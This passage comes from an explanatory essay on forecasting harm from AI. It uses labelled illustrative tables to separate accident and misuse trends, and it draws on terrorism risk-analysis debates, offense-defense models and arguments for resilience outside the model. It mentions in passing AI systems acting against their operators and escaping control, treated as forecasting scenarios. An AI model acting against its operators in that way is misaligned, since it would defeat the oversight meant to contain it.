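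METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and examine their training data. A record of what the system did would be enough to investigate most accidents, but whether learning carries over from one version to the next depends on what was in each model's training data, which only the developers can currently see.

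## How should a forecaster use the distinction?

A forecaster can give accidents and misuse separate trends and add the results. Nobody yet has the figures to do this properly for AI, so the numbers below are invented, but they help show which assumptions the answer depends on.

### Two trends in one forecast

Let a be today's harm per unit of use from accidents, and m today's harm per unit of use from misuse. Suppose accidents halve every decade, roughly as the risk of death in air travel has done, and misuse changes by a fraction g each year. After t years, harm per unit of use is

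$$h(t) = a \cdot 2^{-t/10} + m(1+g)^{t}$$

Start with 100 units, 70 from accidents and 30 from misuse, and keep misuse flat (g = 0).

| Years from now | Accidents | Misuse | Total | Misuse as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 30 | 100 | 30% |
| 10 | 35 | 30 | 65 | 46% |
| 20 | 17.5 | 30 | 47.5 | 63% |
| 30 | 8.75 | 30 | 38.75 | 77% |

Misuse stays at 30 in this forecast. Its share grows because accidents become rarer, so a rising share is not in itself a sign that safeguards are wearing out. The total falls more slowly each decade and can never drop below 30. A forecaster who saw the 35% fall in the first decade and assumed the same for each of the next two would predict 27.5 after thirty years, not 38.75.

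The next table varies the starting mix and the trend in misuse. Accidents still halve every decade.

| Accidents / misuse today | Misuse per year | Total after 10 years | After 20 | After 30 | Misuse as a share after 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 / 30 | falls 2% | 59.5 | 37.5 | 25.1 | 65% |
| 70 / 30 | flat | 65 | 47.5 | 38.8 | 77% |
| 70 / 30 | rises 3% | 75.3 | 71.7 | 81.6 | 89% |
| 30 / 70 | falls 2% | 72.2 | 54.2 | 41.9 | 91% |
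| 30 / 70 | flat | 85 | 77.5 | 73.8 | 95% |
| 30 / 70 | rises 3% | 109.1 | 133.9 | 173.7 | 98% |

A fall of 2% a year is modest compared with the long-run decline in British card fraud.

The third row is the most misleading. Harm per use falls for about 17 years, to about 71, and then starts to rise. Until then the record would look like a slower version of aviation's, and anyone who extended the trend would miss the rise.

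The halving of accidents is also an assumption, and such a decline can stop, as it did on American roads. If AI accidents halved once and then levelled off, the total in the second row would stay at 65.

### Which assumption matters most?

Growth in use matters most for total harm. If use grows tenfold every decade, total harm in the flat-misuse forecast with a 70/30 start rises from 100 units to 650, then 4,750, then 38,750. Total harm also rises in every other row of the table. Over thirty years, use grows a thousandfold, while the best and worst rows end up differing by a factor of seven.

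These totals assume that misuse grows as fast as use. If the number of attackers and the damage each did stayed constant, misuse would stay at 30 units while use grew a thousandfold. Total harm after thirty years would then be about 8,800 instead of 38,750, and nearly all of it would be accidents. So a forecaster who expects rapid growth has to decide whether new users will include new attackers or only new victims for existing ones. That matters more than whether misuse per use changes by 2% or 3% a year.

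For harm per use, the starting mix matters more at first, and the misuse trend matters more from about the seventeenth year. Changing the mix from 70/30 to 30/70 moves the total after ten years by 20 units, while changing the misuse trend from a 2% annual fall to a 3% annual rise moves it by 16. After thirty years, the same changes move the total by 35 units for the mix and 56 for the trend. A five-year forecast therefore needs a good estimate of how much harm is misuse today, and a thirty-year forecast needs a good estimate of whether defences last.

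Two forecasters can agree on what AI will be able to do and how many people will use it, and still expect opposite trends in safety. One who starts from the first row expects harm per use to fall by three-quarters in thirty years, while one who starts from the last row expects it to rise by nearly three-quarters. They disagree about who causes the harm and how long repairs last, and no test of a model's abilities can settle that. An AI that acts against its operators adds to the disagreement, because each forecaster has to decide which trend it belongs to.

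### Forecasting an attacker's choices

Engineers forecast accidents by multiplying the frequency of each event in a chain, a method called probabilistic risk assessment. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) applied it to bioterrorism. Its assessment followed each possible attack through 17 steps, including the choice of target, the choice of one of 28 biological agents, and the chance that the authorities would intervene. Experts estimated a probability for each branch. A computer multiplied the probabilities along each path by the deaths at its end and ranked the agents by the result. DHS said it based the method on studies of nuclear reactor safety.

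The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed the assessment at DHS's request. *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, a chapter of the 2008 review, argues that the assessment should calculate attackers' choices instead of taking them as inputs. If scientists discovered that one of the agents was far more effective than anyone had thought, the assessment's estimate of deaths would change, but its probability that terrorists would choose that agent would not. Terrorists can also react to what the United States does, so fixed probabilities don't represent their choices well.

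Some of the faults had nothing to do with attackers. DHS scaled its results so that the average risks of the 28 agents added up to one. If a new alarm cut the expected deaths from every agent to a third, none of the published results would change. A forecaster who reported only misuse's share of AI harm would hide progress in the same way. DHS also miscalculated repeat attacks. If each further attack has a 90% chance of success, an attacker who succeeds once should carry out ten successful attacks on average before being stopped. DHS's formula gave 1.25, and an attempted correction gave 91.

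*Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), by five of the reviewers, restates the argument about attackers. If experts had assessed the attacks of September 2001 in this way, they would have given small probabilities to the choice of the World Trade Center and to the choice of aircraft as weapons. Multiplying those probabilities would have made the risk look insignificant.

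The method goes wrong in how it weights the paths. Multiplication alone is not the problem, because the method adds up all the paths, including the many other combinations of target and weapon. Suppose there are 100 possible plans, of which one would kill 3,000 people and the others ten each. If experts think all the plans equally likely, the expected toll of an attack is about 40. But an attacker who compares the plans and wants to kill as many people as possible will choose the deadliest one, so the expected toll is 3,000.

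Parnell and colleagues recommend models that calculate the attacker's best choice. In one such model, the defender makes visible investments, the attacker picks the most damaging response to them, and the defender then uses what it invested in to limit the damage.

### In defence of probabilities

DHS answered a draft of the review in May 2008, partly with a technical note by the risk analysts Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt. They accepted that terrorists adapt, but argued that analysts can estimate the probability of an attack given current defences and revise it when the defences change. They thought this was fundamentally no different from estimating the risk of an earthquake given what geologists currently know. It is also easier to compare probabilities than to estimate absolute ones. Few people could put a figure on the chance of a radiological attack in the next ten years, but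 many would agree that it is more likely than a nuclear attack because it is easier to carry out.

The note's backers polled seven experts, and five agreed that the method is useful for terrorism. The other two had reservations about using it alone and wanted to keep it but add other methods. Because the experts did not necessarily know the 2006 assessment, they were asked about the approach in general, so the poll does not address most of the review's specific complaints.

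Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, disputed the claim that there is no fundamental difference. Gerald Brown had been one of the reviewers, so their critique was not independent, but readers can check their examples with arithmetic.

Attackers can react to a forecast, and earthquakes can't. In the simplest example, experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who has read the ranking avoids the top two, because defenders will be ready for them, and the bottom two, because they probably won't work. He chooses the third, so the forecast is wrong because he read it. If he were instead unsure of his chances and simply copied the experts' first choice, any ranking would come true, including a random one.

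Keeping the forecast secret doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker can do his own research. Brown and Cox imagine an attacker with two plans. Plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B 60%, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can spend the whole budget on one target, which cuts the deaths from a successful attack there to 100,000, or split it between both, which cuts them to 200,000 at either. Plan B looks like the one to guard against, but the attacker may be able to find out in advance whether B would work and switch to A if it wouldn't. The expected deaths are as follows.

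| Defence | Attacker cannot test plan B | Attacker can test plan B first |
|---|---|---|
| Guard heavily against B | 60,000 | 180,000 |
| Guard lightly against both | 120,000 | 144,000 |

Guarding heavily against B is best if the attacker has no more information than the defender. If the attacker can test the plan, light protection for both saves 36,000 more lives on average than this. When nobody knows what the attacker can find out, Brown and Cox advise choosing the defence whose worst case is least bad, which here is light protection for both.

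In their numbers, the chance of a successful attack rises from 60% to 72% when the attacker can research both plans, even though they also claim that the defender's risk is lowest in this case. They reason that the attacker gives up if neither plan would work. That reduces the chance of an attempt from 100% to 72%, but every attempt now succeeds. In the harm equation from earlier, A falls and s rises by more.

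The defender in the example can still use probabilities. If the defender thinks the chance that the attacker can test plan B is below 62.5%, guarding heavily against B is better. If it is above 62.5%, protecting both is better. Ezell and von Winterfeldt's approach would work here if analysts treated the attacker's knowledge as uncertain. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, a reply to Ezell, Brown and Cox (2011) insist that analysts cannot account for what only the attacker knows. But they also accept that the method's usefulness depends on how people apply it, so the two sides disagree less than their tone suggests.

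### Records that reflect past choices

Another of Brown and Cox's examples is about the historical record itself. The data are invented.

| Who attacked | Successes with method A | Successes with method B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| Everyone | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Method B works better for both groups, but a defender who has only the last row will strengthen the defences against method A. B looks weak in that row because ordinary attackers made nearly all the attempts with it. If everyone who used A switched to B and succeeded at their group's usual rate, the share of all attacks that succeed would rise from 29% to 49%. The example leaves out why elite attackers, who supposedly know that B is better, almost always chose A. If B takes them much more money or effort,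 they might not switch.

The same mistake is easy to make with AI safeguards. A safeguard that has stopped 99% of attempts may have faced almost only amateurs, as many defences had before Nasr and colleagues tailored attacks to them.

Flat records can mislead in another way. In their reply, Brown and Cox quote an evaluation of a Pentagon system for predicting political crises. Simple models that relied on the previous period's outcome came close to the system's targets of 80% accuracy and 70% precision. But a model that relies only on the last outcome will miss every outbreak of conflict and every ending. Similarly, a forecast that misuse will stay flat will be right in most years but will miss the year when attackers find a better method.

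### When more investment helps attackers first

A flat trend is also a strange thing to expect if both sides are about to get much better tools. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale*, asked what happens when attackers and defenders both increase their effort. Their model of software has N flaws. The attacker puts in effort A and the defender effort D, measured so that one unit finds one flaw on average. The number of flaws that the attacker has found and the defender has missed is

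$$S = \min(N, A) \times \frac{N - \min(N, D)}{N}$$

Suppose there are ten flaws, and an attacker and a defender work equally hard to find them. If each finds one, the attacker has 0.9 usable flaws on average, because the defender will probably have found a different one. If each finds five, the attacker has 2.5 on average. If each finds eight, the average falls to 1.6, and if each finds all ten, the attacker has none. More effort on both sides helps the attacker until each side finds half the flaws, and helps the defender after that.

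Ground invasions follow the same pattern in their model. A small army can guard only part of a border, and the invader goes through a gap, as Germany did in 1940 when it went around the Maginot Line fortifications, which France had not extended along the Belgian border. A defender with enough troops can cover the whole border. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect this pattern wherever the number of places to attack is limited, extra effort in one place eventually stops helping, and the defender has the advantage when both sides have covered the same place. They think defence against drone swarms may meet these conditions, but missile defence probably does not.

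Ross Anderson's imagined defender, who finds 1% of a million flaws in a year, is at the far left of this curve. If he and his attacker both worked ten times as hard, the attacker would have about nine usable flaws instead of one. Better AI tools have the same effect as more effort, so on this model they help attackers at first wherever defenders have found only a small fraction of the flaws in their software. If the tools become good enough to find most flaws faster than programmers add new ones, defenders win. Tools that lead both sides to the same flaws also help defenders.

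The model assumes that the defender repairs every flaw he finds. If he repairs only a fraction r, the attacker has A × (1 − rD/N) usable flaws. With equal effort, this number peaks when each side has found N/(2r) flaws, which happens before all the flaws are found only if r is more than one half. In Verizon's data, organisations fully patched 26% of their known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025. At that rate, the attacker's supply would keep growing until both sides had found all ten flaws, and 7.4 of them would still be open. Verizon's figure is only a rough guide to r because it covers flaws that organisations already knew attackers were using, but it suggests that slow repairs could prevent the shift towards defence.

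A forecaster who accepts the argument should assume that misuse will rise before it falls. The model does not predict when the fall will begin. If misuse rises 3% a year for ten years and then falls 2% a year, the 70/30 forecast gives totals of 75, 50 and 36 after ten, twenty and thirty years. Those totals are higher than with flat misuse at ten and twenty years, and slightly lower at thirty.

### Defences outside the model

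The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the main defences against misuse belong outside AI models, at the points where someone tries to use a model's output to do harm. They made the case in a 2025 essay, summarised in Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). *AI safety is not a model property*, from their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, explains why. The same persuasive email can be used for marketing or phishing, so a criminal can get a model to write one without defeating any safeguard. An email provider is better placed to tell whether a message is phishing, because it can see who sent it, where its links lead and how many people received it.

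In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that keeping dangerous abilities out of circulation depends on a single barrier. They estimate that models anyone can download are at most a few months behind the best ones. In the two-trend forecast, if misuse is rising 3% a year, a six-month delay makes misuse in any given year about 1.5% lower than it would otherwise be. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather put the effort into resilience, helping society withstand attacks wherever they come from. For biological weapons, that includes screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials.

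Their best precedent is fuzzing, in which a program feeds software huge numbers of odd inputs to make it fail. Fuzzers have been better than people at making software fail this way for years, and anyone can download one. They became mainly a defensive tool, partly because defenders have fuller access to the systems they test.

Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to change the economy slowly because organisations take years to adopt new tools, but they concede that attackers don't have to wait for that. In the early days of the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down leading websites, and they accept that AI might upset the balance between attackers and defenders again. They also admit that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended, and that the US government is bad at the coordinated work that resilience needs.

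The journalist Derek Thompson, whom they are answering, agrees with them about jobs but not about risk. He argues that AI's abilities emerge in ways even its developers don't foresee, and that this justifies extraordinary government action. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of their claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control AI systems without aligning them. If control without alignment fails, defences designed to stop human criminals may not stop the AI itself. A milder critic, oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, thinks their policies may be right because AI is not normal. She argues that this makes slowing down defenders especially dangerous.

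The biggest difficulty seems to be one they concede. Attackers can use a new model the day it comes out, while resilience depends on thousands of hospitals, schools and councils, which take longest to install patches. The approach looks strongest where a few companies can act for everyone, as email providers, banks and DNA suppliers can. Model safeguards can still give those companies more time. The experts who forecast the risk of a human-caused epidemic assumed both kinds of defence together, so their answers can't show how much each contributes.

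### Which base rate to use

Aviation's base rate suits AI harm that nobody is trying to cause, if people can trace each failure to its source and someone has a strong reason to fix it. According to Austin ML Journal Club, Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about incentives by contrasting aviation and self-driving cars, where it is clear who caused the harm and who is liable, with social media, where it isn't. Aviation's base rate is therefore a good fit for driverless-car crashes. The flat safety record of American roads may be a better guide to everyday chatbot errors, because hardly anyone records them or is held liable for them.

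Software's record is a suitable precedent for misuse where attackers lose almost nothing when an attempt fails and each potential victim has to adopt the defence separately. Most AI-assisted fraud is like this. The record is too poor to supply a rate, though, so it is mainly a reason not to assume a decline. A forecaster can get rates from British card fraud, which fell 5% a year over the whole period since 1991 but has shown no change since 2011. Where attackers must pass a checkpoint that someone controls, hijacking is a better precedent than software or card fraud.

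For a product that faces both accidents and misuse, a forecaster should project each harm separately and add the results, rather than average their rates of decline. If harm starts at 100, with 70 from accidents falling 6.7% a year and 30 from misuse staying constant, the total after thirty years is 39. Using the weighted average decline of 4.7% a year gives 24 instead, because it doesn't account for misuse becoming a larger share of the total as accidents fall.

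A forecaster who is unsure which precedent applies needs a different kind of mixture, one that gives each possible outcome a probability. Suppose the forecaster thinks harm from AI systems acting against their operators is equally likely to halve every decade or stay flat. If harm starts at 100, after thirty years it would be either 12.5 or 100. The average is 56, but someone choosing a defence needs to know both possible outcomes.

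Neither record helps much with events that have never happened, such as a lasting loss of control over AI. The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok used a much larger reference class, centuries of war deaths, to argue that the balance between attack and defence rarely changes, whatever people invent. A reply, *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, agrees that the lack of a long-run trend hints at some kind of stability, but objects that war deaths do not measure that balance, because they also depend on how often countries go to war and how many people they send. For events like these, a forecaster can only draw on expert estimates, give a wide range, and follow Brown and Cox's advice to prefer defences whose worst case is tolerable.

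New data will only slowly show which row of the table is right. Suppose there are 100 misuse incidents a year today and use stays constant. Five years later, the annual count would be about 90 if misuse falls 2% a year and about 116 if it rises 3%. Chance alone moves a count of that size by about ten in either direction, and the variation is larger because attacks tend to come in clusters. One year's count would often not be enough to distinguish the two trends, even if everyone counted incidents the same way throughout.
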